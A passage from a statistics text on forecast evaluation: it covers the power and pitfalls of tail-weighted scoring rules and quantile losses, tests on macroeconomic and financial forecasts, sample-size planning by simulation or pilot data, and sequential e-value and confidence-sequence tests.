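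An earlier draft, *Localising Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2023), found that the advantage of censoring over conditioning is greatest when few outcomes are expected in the tail. This fits the Laplace example, because a conditional score uses only the outcomes in the region.

### Weights on an interval

The threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored CRPS differ for an interval around the centre. De Punder and colleagues compared them on the normal and t forecasts, with an expected 200 outcomes between −r and r. The threshold-weighted CRPS had somewhat less power than the censored CRPS, except when r was near 1 and the outcomes came from the normal distribution.

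Lower power is a minor drawback, but an interval weight can also reverse the ranking of two forecasts. The 2023 draft gives an example in which the true distribution is skewed, with a heavier left tail than right. One forecast has exactly the right density between −1 and 1 but has the two tails swapped. The other has the wrong shape between −1 and 1 but nearly the right tails. When the weight is on that interval, the second forecast has the better expected threshold-weighted CRPS.

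The true distribution gives 21% probability to outcomes below −1 and 15% to outcomes above 1, and the forecast with the swapped tails reverses these figures. Its distribution function is therefore 0.06 too low throughout the interval from −1 to 1, so its expected loss is about 0.06² × 2, or 0.007. The loss of the other forecast is negligible by comparison. A Diebold–Mariano test would need about 1,200 independent cases to reach 80% power, and it would then favour the forecast with the wrong density in that interval.

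More data would only make this result firmer, because the score also counts errors about the side on which outcomes fall.

### Losses at a single extreme quantile

Banks often care about one extreme quantile rather than a whole tail. In *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, Bauer (2025) simulated Diebold–Mariano tests of forecasts of such a quantile. The loss is the quantile penalty ρ_α from the third form of the CRPS, so the test is like one on a quantile-weighted CRPS with all the weight at one level.

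The simulated daily returns follow Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1. One forecaster reports the true quantile and the other the quantile of a standard normal distribution. The 1% quantiles are −2.65 and −2.33, so the normal forecaster underestimates the risk. The table gives the percentage of 50,000 samples in which a two-sided 5% test favoured the right forecaster, then the percentage in which it favoured the wrong one. Expected shortfall is the average return on days below the quantile.

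| Forecast | 251 days | 500 days | 1,000 days | 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% quantile | 0.9 / 3.8 | 2.3 / 3.8 | 5.4 / 1.4 | 15.2 / 0.3 |
| 1% quantile with expected shortfall | 0.5 / 8.6 | 2.2 / 4.3 | 8.3 / 1.1 | 36.1 / 0.1 |
| 10% quantile | 18.2 / 0.1 | 26.0 / 0.0 | 41.5 / 0.0 | 76.8 / 0.0 |

With one year of data, a significant result at the 1% level was about four times as likely to favour the wrong forecaster as the right one. Even ten years of data gave only 15% power.

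Both results follow from how the quantile loss is calculated. On 98.5% of days the return is above both forecasts, and the normal forecaster's loss is lower by 0.01 × 0.32, or 0.0032. When the return is below both forecasts, the true quantile has the lower loss by 0.99 × 0.32, or 0.32, so one such day offsets 99 ordinary ones. A year should contain about 2.5 such days, but if we ignore the few returns between the two forecasts, the test rejects in favour of the true quantile only if there are at least eight. In about 2% of one-year samples no return falls below either forecast, so the normal forecaster has the lower loss by the same amount every day. This is the same empty-tail problem that occurs with threshold-weighted scores.

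The results are much better at the 10% level partly because there are more outcomes and partly because the normal forecaster overstates the risk at this level. Its 10% quantile is −1.28, while the true one is −1.08. The preference for less cautious forecasts therefore makes the test more likely to favour the correct forecast.

Bauer confirmed this asymmetry with forecasters who use the right distribution but report the wrong quantile. For a 1% quantile and 251 days, the test's detection rate was 14.4% for a forecaster who reported the 0.5% quantile and 1.0% for one who reported the 1.5% quantile. If a bank understated its risk by reporting its 2.5% quantile as its 1% quantile, the test would detect this 5% of the time after one year, 37% after four and 81% after ten.

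The test was less reliable when the volatility of returns changed over time. In 10,000 simulations with a standard volatility model, tests on 251 days of 1% quantile forecasts favoured the right forecaster in 0.5% of samples and the wrong one in 10.1%. With 2,500 days, they favoured the right forecaster in 8.6% of samples and the wrong one in 0.8%. When the loss difference had the wrong sign, the estimate of its variance was often too low, which made the t-statistic too large in magnitude.

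### When weighting gains power, loses it or misleads

Across these experiments, the effect of weighting depends on where the two forecasts err and on how many outcomes fall in the region.

| Situation | Effect of weighting the score |
|---|---|
| The forecasts differ only inside the region | None: the threshold-weighted and unweighted CRPS tests are identical |
| One forecast is correct everywhere | No clear gain over unweighted scores at the same n, and a loss against the logarithmic score at extreme thresholds |
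| The forecasts err in opposite tails | A large gain at moderate thresholds |
| The only error is outside the region | Power falls to zero, as the user would want |
| The better forecast has the heavier tail and few outcomes exceed r | Wrong-direction rejections |
| The weight is on an interval and a forecast errs about the side on which outcomes fall | The score can favour the forecast with the wrong density inside the interval |

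The number of outcomes in the region is the easiest of these conditions to check. In Bauer's static simulations, the expected number of returns below the true 1% quantile was 2.5, 5, 10 and 25 for the four sample sizes, and wrong-direction rejections occurred in 3.8%, 3.8%, 1.4% and 0.3% of samples. De Punder and colleagues found almost no wrong-direction rejections with censored scores when the expected number of outcomes in the region was 20. Twenty outcomes in the region seems a reasonable minimum before trusting a rejection in favour of the lighter tail. It does not ensure adequate power, since the quantile test failed to detect the better forecaster in about 85% of samples even with 25 expected returns below the 1% quantile.

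## Tests on economic and financial forecasts

In a simulation, the researcher knows which forecast is better and can count the test's mistakes. Nobody knows which forecast is better for real inflation or stock returns, so an application can only show which differences a test detects in the available samples. The samples in this section range from 40 quarters to several thousand days.

### Growth and inflation over 106 quarters

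Lerch and colleagues compared models that forecast US output growth and inflation from the first quarter of 1985 to the second quarter of 2011. Their baseline is an autoregression, which predicts a variable from its own recent values and assumes the typical size of the shocks is constant. A more flexible version lets the coefficients and the size of the shocks drift over time. Each forecast uses only data available at the time. The table gives the mean CRPS in percentage points.

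| | Baseline | Flexible model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, one quarter ahead | 0.330 | 0.292 | 12% |
| Growth, four quarters ahead | 0.359 | 0.329 | 8% |
| Inflation, one quarter ahead | 0.167 | 0.143 | 14% |
| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 0.187 | 0.156 | 17% |

They ran a two-sided Diebold–Mariano test for each row, once with the CRPS and once with the logarithmic score. Seven of the eight p-values lay between 0.00 and 0.06.

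With 106 independent cases, a test has 80% power if the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.27, and a p-value of 0.06 corresponds to an observed ratio of 0.18. Improvements of around 10% were therefore close to the smallest that a test on this record could reliably detect. They were probably detectable only because the baseline made the same error quarter after quarter. The baseline was also fitted to data from the more turbulent decades before 1985, and its prediction intervals were generally wider than those of the flexible model.

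Two larger models, which forecast growth, inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate together, did not beat the simpler ones. Lerch and colleagues suspect that these models had too many parameters for the data.

### Professional forecasters over 80 quarters

The European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks about 80 institutions every quarter for the probability that inflation, growth and unemployment will fall in each of several ranges. About 60 answer, and the bank publishes the average of their probabilities. Coroneo and colleagues tested these averages on the 80 survey rounds from 2000 to 2019, one and two years ahead, against three simple benchmarks:

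- a normal distribution with the mean and variance of all past data;
- a normal distribution centred on the latest observed value (a random walk);
- the previous round of the same survey.

This gives six comparisons for each variable. The table counts those in which the survey had a significantly better ranked probability score, which is the CRPS for ranges. The tests are one-sided at the 5% level and use the Bartlett variance estimate with fixed-smoothing critical values.

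| | 2000–2009 (40 rounds) | 2010–2019 (40 rounds) | All 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Growth | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Inflation | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Even with 80 rounds, the survey did not show an advantage over very simple forecasts in eight of the 18 comparisons, mainly because the score differences were strongly correlated over time. Against the random walk for growth one year ahead, the mean difference was 0.75, the standard deviation 1.70 and the correlation between neighbouring quarters 0.72. The test statistic would have been 3.9 if the quarters had been independent. With the Bartlett estimate it was 2.13, so the 80 rounds were equivalent to about 23 independent ones. With the periodogram estimate it was 1.79, which is not significant at the 5% level.

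Coroneo and colleagues also found that tests using the usual normal critical values rejected more often, especially with 40 rounds, and they regard some of the extra rejections as spurious. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed‐smoothing asymptotics*, had similarly concluded that the advantage of this survey and its US counterpart over a random walk was partly spurious.

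The survey did better after 2010. Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2024), in *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples*, interpret this as a sign that forecasters changed their practice after the financial crisis, but the table is weak evidence for that. With 40 correlated rounds, the same true advantage can easily produce a significant result in one decade and a non-significant one in the other. A test of the change would compare the mean score differences of the two decades. The benchmarks may also have become worse. After 2009, for example, the normal distribution based on all past data included the recession, which probably made it too wide for the calmer decade that followed.

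For growth two years ahead, the survey scored worse than the benchmark, a normal distribution based on past data, but the difference was not significant over 80 rounds (the test statistic was −1.38). Coroneo and colleagues also ran an encompassing test, in which the null hypothesis is that mixing the benchmark into the survey forecast would not improve it. They clearly rejected this hypothesis, with a statistic of 2.60, which shows that the survey forecast left out something useful. The best mixture gave the benchmark a weight of 92%.

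### What the choice of score changes

The only large p-value in the comparison by Lerch and colleagues, 0.37, came from the logarithmic score for growth four quarters ahead. This seems to be due to the roughly 11 quarters in which growth was below 0.1%. In those quarters the flexible model's logarithmic score was worse than the baseline's by 1.31 on average, which cancelled more than half of its advantage from the other quarters. Under the CRPS, the same low-growth quarters cancelled only about 25% of the advantage. The flexible model's narrower forecasts were usually an improvement, but the logarithmic score penalises a narrow forecast heavily in a recession.

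The logarithmic score was more powerful than the CRPS for daily stock returns. Holzmann and Klar used a GARCH model, in which each day's variance depends on the previous day's variance and squared error, and estimated it on the latest 500 days to forecast the next day's return. They compared normal and Student's t shocks over 1,505 days of S&P 500 returns, and the t statistic was 1.26 with the CRPS and 3.31 with the logarithmic score. If the true signal-to-noise ratios equalled the observed ones, the CRPS test would need about 7,400 trading days (29 years) for 80% power, and the logarithmic-score test about 1,100. The second figure is probably too low, since significant results tend to overstate the true difference.

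The two scores differ by a factor of nearly seven here, compared with 5% to 24% for the errors in mean and spread in an earlier section. One reason is that the two models have almost the same variance but differ in the peak and tails, and the CRPS is less sensitive to those differences. Changing volatility probably widens the gap, because turbulent days dominate the standard error of the CRPS difference.

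The quadratic probability score ignores distance, so it gives no credit for probability in the range next to the outcome. With this score, the survey forecasts were significantly better over all 80 rounds in only four of the 18 comparisons, down from ten. Coroneo and colleagues infer that the forecasters often put much of their probability close to the outcome but just missed it.

### What the weight changes

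Lerch and colleagues repeated their comparison with the threshold-weighted CRPS, giving weight only to growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%. About 10% of the quarters fell in each region. The flexible model still had the best or joint-best score in all four cases, and its relative advantage over the baseline was often larger than before. One quarter ahead, its score was 16% lower than the baseline's for growth and 31% lower for inflation. But the p-values were generally larger than with the unweighted CRPS.

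This happened because, in this sample, the region contributed only 0.010 of the total CRPS difference of 0.038 for growth one quarter ahead. The weighted test therefore discarded about 74% of the flexible model's advantage and depended mostly on a few quarters of weak growth.

They also averaged the ordinary scores over only the extreme quarters, which is the mistake behind the forecaster's dilemma. The ranking changed completely, and the flexible model was no longer best in any of the cases. By this measure, all four models also seemed to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, which makes no sense.

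Holzmann and Klar compared the Student's t version of their model with a version whose shocks follow a skewed t distribution, using 1,525 days of data on Deutsche Bank shares. Weighting the score reversed the sign of the difference between the two versions. Positive t statistics in the table favour the skewed version.

| Weight on | CRPS | Logarithmic or censored likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| All returns | −0.54 | −0.39 |
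| Losses beyond 1% | 1.38 | 2.38 |
| All losses | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| All gains | −1.67 | −1.93 |
| Gains beyond 1% | −1.44 | −1.33 |

The two models look equal overall because each is ahead on one side, which is the situation in which weighting helped in the simulations.

Only one of the eight weighted statistics in the table, the 2.38, exceeds 1.96 in size, and it is not based on the CRPS. This is weaker evidence than Holzmann and Klar suggest when they call the skewed version significantly better for losses and the symmetric version clearly superior for gains. About 460 of the returns, or 30%, were losses beyond 1%, so an empty tail does not explain the lack of significant results. Holzmann and Klar also report 108 different t statistics across both shares and all pairs of models, scores and weights. If every pair of forecasts were equally good, about five of these would be expected to exceed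 1.96 in size by chance.

For the S&P 500, weighting made a CRPS test significant. The same comparison of the symmetric and skewed versions gave a t statistic of 1.22 with the unweighted CRPS and 2.44 with the weight on all losses. The gains had added noise and a slight difference in the other direction (−0.28). An investor who had decided in advance to look at losses would have had reason to prefer the skewed version.

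### How many of six models a score could eliminate

To compare more than two forecasting methods, an analyst can build a model confidence set by repeatedly testing whether all remaining methods have equal expected scores and dropping the worst one after each rejection. De Punder and colleagues use the size of this set to judge how well a score separates methods. They start with six methods in each application and drop a method if its p-value is below 0.10. They compute the p-values from the largest Diebold–Mariano statistic among all pairs, using a bootstrap that resamples blocks of consecutive cases.

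Their applications are daily returns on the S&P 500 and on a pair of US energy and financial funds, US inflation, and daily temperatures in the Netherlands. They compared censored scores, which keep the probability of the region, with conditional scores, which ignore it. Across the applications, the conditional scores left a larger set in 56% of cases, and their sets were on average 1.82 times as large. Adding a score for the probability of the region, as Holzmann and Klar had proposed, reduced these figures to 27–37% and 1.18–1.32. Much of the conditional scores' disadvantage therefore came from ignoring this probability.

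The scores differ widely, which these averages do not show. For the pair of funds, the region of interest was days on which both returns were low. Six sizes of region and forecasts one and five days ahead make 12 settings. A score can eliminate at most five methods in each setting, or 60 in total. The quadratic and spherical scores are based on the forecast density, like the logarithmic score, and the energy score is the version of the CRPS for several variables. The following totals count the p-values below 0.10.

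| Underlying score | Eliminated by the censored version | Eliminated by the conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 44 | 34 |
| Quadratic | 44 | 39 |
| Spherical | 46 | 42 |
| Energy | 13 | 28 |

When censored, the three density-based scores eliminated more than three times as many methods as the energy score, on the same days and with the same weight. Censoring generally had an advantage, except with the energy score. The conditional version of the energy score is not necessarily better, because nobody knows which of the eliminated methods should have been eliminated, and conditional scores sometimes favoured the wrong forecast in the simulations.

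In their S&P 500 application, De Punder and colleagues used 6,777 returns and a moving estimation window of 1,000. With the weight on the lowest 15% of returns, tests using the threshold-weighted CRPS eliminated five of the six methods one day ahead, leaving a model that uses volatility measured within the day, but eliminated none five days ahead. The number of days was almost the same, so the gap between the methods must have shrunk relative to the noise. One plausible reason is that today's volatility is less informative about returns five days ahead.

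The advantage of censoring for the S&P 500 also depended on the procedure. With a 750-day estimation window and a different statistic for choosing which method to drop, the conditional scores with the added probability score left sets of methods about 20% smaller than the censored scores did for one-day-ahead forecasts.

De Punder and colleagues had 180 monthly inflation forecasts and focused on inflation within one percentage point of the 2% target. Six months ahead, the censored likelihood score eliminated four of the six methods, and the conditional likelihood score eliminated one. At 24 months, the censored likelihood score eliminated none, probably because 180 overlapping 24-month inflation rates cover only seven or eight separate periods. The bootstrap used blocks of five months, which are too short to reproduce the correlation between overlapping rates, so the other scores that did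 eliminate methods at this horizon may have eliminated too many.

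## Estimating the required sample size by simulation

The formula n ≈ 7.85σ²/δ² assumes that the test statistic is nearly normal and that its standard error is accurate. Either assumption can fail if the score differences are skewed or correlated, or if only a few outcomes fall in the region of interest. An analyst can avoid both assumptions by simulating the planned comparison thousands of times and counting how often the test identifies the better forecaster.

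### The procedure

1. Choose a true distribution for the outcomes, including any correlation between neighbouring cases.
2. Choose forecasts A and B so that B's expected score is better by the smallest difference worth detecting.
3. Draw n outcomes and compute both scores, and so d, for each.
4. Run exactly the test planned for the real data, with the same variance estimate and critical value.
5. Record whether the test favours B, favours A or does not reject. Count samples with a standard error of zero separately.
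6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 R times. The share of samples in which the test favours B is the power, and the share in which it favours A is the rate of wrong-direction rejections.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for a range of n, and take the smallest n at which the power reaches the target, such as 80%.

The user of the forecasts has to supply the difference in step 2. Suppose temperatures have a standard deviation of 3 °C and a CRPS difference of 0.05 °C would matter. If B is correct and A's only error is a bias, that bias has to be 0.73 °C to produce this difference. The formula then gives about 560 days as a starting point for the search.

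The required n depends on how the forecasters differ as well as on δ. The earlier pairs with biases of 0.5 and 0.4 had the same δ but needed about 40 cases when the biases had the same sign and 3,300 when they had opposite signs. The simulated forecasters should therefore differ in the way the real ones probably do. An analyst who cannot guess how the real ones differ can simulate several possibilities and plan for the largest n.

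The true distribution should also resemble the real data. Bauer set the parameters of the simulated returns close to values estimated from stock indices, and kept the parameters of the competing models fixed to exclude estimation error. If the real forecasters will re-estimate their models as data arrive, the simulation should include this re-estimation, because estimation error changes both δ and σ.

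The simulation must update any test setting that depends on the sample size n. For example, the default bandwidth for the fixed-b test in Shin and Schor's ForeComp software rises from 9 for 40 cases to 17 for 160.

### Simulation error

The estimated power is itself a proportion from a random sample. If the true power is p, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/R).

When the true power is 80%, the standard error of the simulated power is 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 simulated data sets and 0.4 points with 10,000. Near 80% power, an error of 1.3 points shifts the estimated sample size by about 3%, or four cases out of 130, so 1,000 data sets are enough for most plans.

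Estimating the probability of a rare event takes more repetitions. If the test favours the wrong forecaster in 0.5% of samples, a simulation with R = 1,000 repetitions will contain about five such samples, with a standard deviation of about two. With R = 10,000, it will contain about 50, with a standard deviation of about seven.

The power curve is smoother if the largest sample is drawn first and its first n outcomes are used for each smaller n, because neighbouring points then share most of their data. If the formula's assumptions hold, a plot of Φ⁻¹(power) against √n is nearly a straight line, and the analyst can read off n from a line fitted to all the points. A clear bend suggests that the assumptions don't hold.

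To compare two scores, the analyst should run both tests on the same simulated samples. Much of the random variation then cancels in the difference between the two power estimates, just as it does in the difference between the scores of A and B.

### Checking the size

High simulated power means little if the test also rejects too often when the forecasts are equally good. The analyst can check this by repeating the simulation with two forecasts that have the same expected score, such as normal forecasts with means μ and −μ and standard deviation 1 when the true distribution is standard normal. A two-sided test at the 5% level should favour each forecast in about 2.5% of samples.

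This pair is an easy check because d is symmetric around zero. A harder check compares a forecast whose mean is 0.2 too high with one whose mean is right but whose standard deviation is 30% too large. Both have an expected CRPS 0.011 above that of the true distribution, but d is not symmetric. The simulated cases should also have the same correlation over time as those in the power simulation, because correlation was a major cause of false rejections in the earlier examples.

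To check the size of a test that uses a weighted score, the simulation must compare two forecasts that are equally good under that score. With the threshold-weighted CRPS and the weight on the top 5% of a standard normal distribution, forecasts with means of +0.5 and −0.5 are not equally good, since the first has an expected loss of 0.0018 and the second 0.0003. A forecast that is too low by 0.5 has about the same expected loss as one that is too high by 0.25, so those two can be used for the size check.

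The power of tests with different sizes is hard to compare, because a test that rejects too often under the null hypothesis also tends to look powerful. Size-adjusted power corrects for this. For each n, the analyst takes the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the t statistics from the size simulation and uses them as critical values in the power simulation.

Size-adjusted power is useful for choosing between tests, but the analyst should estimate the sample size from unadjusted power because the real test will use its ordinary critical value. If the test's size is far from 5%, the analyst should choose a better test before estimating n.

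### A plan for a mean error of 0.5

Suppose the outcome is standard normal, B is correct and A's mean is off by 0.5 standard deviations. As an earlier section showed, the formula gives about 130 cases for the unweighted CRPS. A simulation with n between 100 and 160 should give a similar figure.

For the weight on the top 5%, the small-error formula gives a required sample size of about 630 cases, of which only about 32 would fall in the tail. The exact mean and standard deviation of d, found by numerical integration, show that this estimate is misleading.

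| Weight on the top 5% | A's mean too high by 0.5 | A's mean too low by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| d if the outcome is below the threshold (95% of cases) | 0.0037 | −0.0005 |
| d if the outcome is extremely high | −0.080 | 0.030 |
| δ | 0.0018 | 0.0003 |
| σ | 0.0101 | 0.0040 |
| Power with 630 cases | 99% | 42% |
| Cases for 80% power | 250 | 1,600 |
| Expected outcomes in the tail, with that many cases | 12 | 80 |

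The power and the required number of cases still rely on the normal approximation, which is doubtful here because d has the same small value in 95% of cases and a much larger value, usually of the opposite sign, in most of the others. As in the earlier simulations, a sample with few outcomes in the tail therefore favours the lighter-tailed forecaster.

In the size check, d has a skewness of −5.6 for the two equally good forecasts with means of +0.25 and −0.5. Skewness measures asymmetry and is 0 for a normal distribution and 2 for an exponential one. According to a standard first-order correction for skewness, a two-sided 5% test on 630 cases would favour the lighter-tailed forecast in about 4.4% of samples and the heavier-tailed one in about 0.6%.

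The two rates still add up to 5%, so a simulation that counted only the total would miss the imbalance. The imbalance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with 1,600 cases the rates would still be about 3.7% and 1.3%. Corrections of this kind are inaccurate when the tail holds only a dozen outcomes, so the analyst has to simulate the plan with 250 cases to find its power.

An analyst who does not know whether A's forecasts are too high or too low should start the simulation at the larger figure of 1,600 cases, which is more than four years of independent daily forecasts. If a record that long is unavailable, the analyst can move the threshold towards the centre, accept lower power or use the unweighted score, preferably deciding before the data arrive.

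### Estimating only the mean and variance

If the normal approximation is good, it is unnecessary to simulate whole samples at every n. Marcotte and colleagues simulated 1,000 single cases for each setting, estimated the mean and variance of the score difference, and calculated the power from them. The required n is then inversely proportional to the square of the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, so they did not have to fit an inverse-square law to simulated power curves.

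The simulations covered 19 types of forecasting error in problems with 16 to 4,096 variables, and represented each forecast by a set of random draws, as an ensemble does. With 30 cases, the mean of one variable had to be wrong by 0.908 standard deviations for the logarithmic score to have 80% power. This is exactly the value from the large-sample formula for that score.

A power p at 30 cases can be converted into a sample size for 80% power:

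n ≈ 30 × (2.49/(1.645 + Φ⁻¹(p)))².

The CRPS powers given earlier were 74% for a wrong mean and 40% for a spread that was too small. They correspond to required sample sizes of about 35 and 96 cases. When a forecast missed the skewness of the outcomes, the power was 26% to 33%, which corresponds to roughly 130 to 185 cases. These conversions are rough because the published powers are averages.

Power also depends on the number of draws per forecast. When there were fewer draws than variables, the power to detect a wrong mean fell below 20%, and the test would have needed about 300 cases. Adding cases always increases power, but adding draws does so only up to a limit. A planning simulation should use as many draws per forecast as the real comparison will, because the noise from a small ensemble increases σ.

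Marcotte and colleagues also checked the normal approximation. With 30 cases, only the 2% of experiments with the heaviest-tailed score differences deviated visibly from it. But they used no tail-weighted scores, so this result does not apply to the plan for the top 5%.

One of their experiments shows how to judge an error by its practical cost. They fitted a forecasting model to solar power data and treated its distribution as the truth. They then changed the forecasts and calculated how much profit an operator would lose by using them to choose which plants to run and how much electricity to promise. Removing all correlation between the variables cost 2.3% of profit, and adding a constant 0.05 to every value cost 5.1%. With 30 cases, a test using the CRPS averaged over the variables almost always detected the added constant, but it detected the missing correlations only 5% of the time,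 which is the false alarm rate. A larger sample would not raise that rate, because the CRPS scores each variable separately and does not measure how they move together.

### Planning from pilot data

Often the analyst already has a short record of both forecasters. Resampling can turn this pilot into a power estimate without any assumption about the shape of the distribution of d:

1. Subtract the pilot's mean from its score differences, and add the smallest difference worth detecting.
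2. Draw n of these values at random, with replacement.
3. Run the test and record the result.
4. Repeat many times and for several values of n.

The first step is essential because without it the simulation treats the pilot's average difference as the true one, although the pilot was too short to measure it accurately. In the running example, the true signal-to-noise ratio is 0.2 and the test needs 196 cases. A pilot of 40 cases estimates the ratio with a standard error of 0.16. If the analyst puts this estimate into the sample size formula, the planned study will have less than 50% power after about 29% of pilots. After another 16%, it will be more than four times as large as necessary. In 10% of pilots, the worse forecaster will have the better average score.

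A sample size estimated from a pilot is more likely to be too small if only significant pilots lead to a larger study, because significant score differences from small samples are too large on average. Resampling the pilot thousands of times does not help, since every resample contains the same error.

The pilot is more useful for estimating σ. With 40 normally distributed differences, the estimate has a standard error of about 11%, which leads to a standard error of about 23% in the required sample size. A cautious analyst can plan with the upper limit of a one-sided 80% confidence interval for σ, which raises the required sample by about 24%, from 196 cases to about 243.

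For a tail-weighted score, a short pilot gives a poor estimate even of σ. A pilot of 40 cases contains on average two outcomes from the top 5%, and 13% of such pilots contain none. Resampling cannot produce extreme outcomes that are missing from the pilot. For a similar reason, Bauer advises caution with bootstrapped critical values when forecasts of extreme quantiles cover no more than two years of daily data. A simulation from an assumed distribution, checked against a longer record of outcomes, is safer. Records of outcomes often go back much further than the forecasts.

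Drawing single days removes any correlation between neighbouring score differences. If that correlation is positive, the estimated sample size will be too small. Drawing blocks of consecutive days preserves the correlation within each block but loses it at the breaks between blocks. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring days, the long-run variance was 3σ². Blocks of 5 days reproduce only 2.2σ², which would give a sample size of about 440 days instead of 590. Blocks of 20 days reproduce 2.8σ², but a pilot of 40 days contains only two separate blocks of that length, so the estimate is very noisy.

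Fitting a time-series model to the pilot avoids the breaks. Shin and Schor's software does this to compare bandwidths. It uses an ARIMA model, which predicts each value from recent values and recent random shocks. For planning, the analyst can subtract the mean from the score differences, fit such a model to them, simulate series longer than the pilot, add the smallest difference worth detecting and run the test at each n.

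Parameters estimated from a short pilot are uncertain, so the simulation is worth repeating with a stronger correlation than the pilot estimate. A model with normal shocks will also not reproduce the skewness of tail-weighted score differences.

### When the sample size cannot be fixed in advance

Analysts often compare forecasters while the outcomes are still arriving, but stopping as soon as the test rejects raises the rate of false rejections. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated this for forecasts of yes-or-no events. They ran a one-sided 5% t-test on the Brier score differences after 150, 300, 450 and 600 cases, and stopped at the first rejection. With two equally good forecasters, the test rejected in 12% of samples, and the rate reached 15% in their simulations. The increase depends on the number of looks at the data,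 so a larger sample does not remove it.

An analyst who can fix the number of looks can use the simulation from the size check to find a higher critical value that keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. For four equally spaced looks and a two-sided test, this value is 2.36 instead of 1.96. For 80% power, the maximum sample in the unweighted plan grows by about 20%, from 130 cases to about 157, but many comparisons will stop earlier.

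An analyst who wants to check the result after every case, with no fixed end, needs a test that is valid at any stopping time. Many of these tests work like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The analyst starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each outcome at odds that cannot increase the capital on average if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the analyst can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as it does. Statisticians call the capital at any given time an e-value.

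Suppose A forecasts a 20% chance of a maximum above 25 °C every day and B forecasts 40%. Under the Brier score, A is at least as good as B if the true probability is 30% or less. We can test this by starting with a capital of 1 and multiplying it by 4/3 on each hot day and by 6/7 on any other day. This is a fair bet at exactly 30%, because 0.3 × 4/3 + 0.7 × 6/7 = 1. If B is right, the capital tends to grow, and by an approximate calculation it has an 80% chance of reaching 20 within about 200 days. A one-sided 5% test with a fixed sample needs about 150 days for the same power.

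These odds make the capital grow fastest if the true probability is 40%. The analyst has to guess that probability, and a poor guess slows the growth. Henzi and Ziegel found that betting on a probability between B's forecast and the midpoint of the two forecasts worked nearly as well as knowing the true probability. Their e-values still had less power than the t-test, and the gap was wider for forecasts two or three steps ahead. For these, the method splits the record into separate series of non-overlapping forecasts and averages their e-values.

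The e-value test's null hypothesis is that forecast A is at least as good as forecast B on every occasion, given what is known at the time. Rejecting it shows only that B is sometimes better. In one comparison of one-day-ahead rain forecasts for Brussels, the e-value was above 100 although the Diebold–Mariano p-value was 0.07.

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test the average difference instead. They use a confidence sequence, a confidence interval for the average expected score difference so far that is updated after every case. With 95% probability, every interval contains the average it estimates, so the analyst can stop and reject whenever the interval excludes zero. The expected difference may change over time, but the main version of the method requires bounded score differences.

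The CRPS has no upper limit, but once A and B have issued their forecasts, the difference d between their scores cannot exceed twice the area between their distribution functions, whatever the outcome. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) uses such a bound to extend sequential comparison with the CRPS to more than two forecasters, and applies its methods to forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and wind gusts. For scores whose differences have no such bound, Choe and Ramdas offer a large-sample version, and *e-Values for Real-Time Residential Electricity Demand Forecast Model Selection* (2024) extends e-values to unbounded scores such as the absolute error.

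A confidence sequence, which remains valid when the results are checked repeatedly, is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. One of the boundaries that Choe and Ramdas describe, tuned to be tightest at n cases, extends 3.04 standard errors on each side in a large sample, instead of 1.96. For 80% power, the test then needs up to 1.9 times as many cases, or about 250 instead of 130 for the mean error of 0.5. In their simulation with 10,000 cases, the ordinary 95% interval missed the true value at some point in far more than 5% of runs. Their confidence sequences for bounded scores never missed it, so they were wider than necessary.

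Their largest example compares win probabilities for 25,165 baseball games from the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by betting odds. The average Brier score was better for the odds by about 0.0016, with a confidence interval from 0.0006 to 0.0027. The odds' advantage became clear only after about 10,000 games.

Newer work reduces this loss of power when the analyst can set a maximum sample size. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) shows how to turn any test designed for a fixed number of cases into a sequential test that gives the same result once all the cases have arrived. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) describes a test that stops early based on the likely result of the fixed-sample test. In its example, power was 90% for the fixed-sample test, 91% for the predictive test and 44% for a standard e-value test, with the two sequential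 tests allowed up to 510 cases. Both methods still require a power calculation, because the analyst has to choose the maximum.
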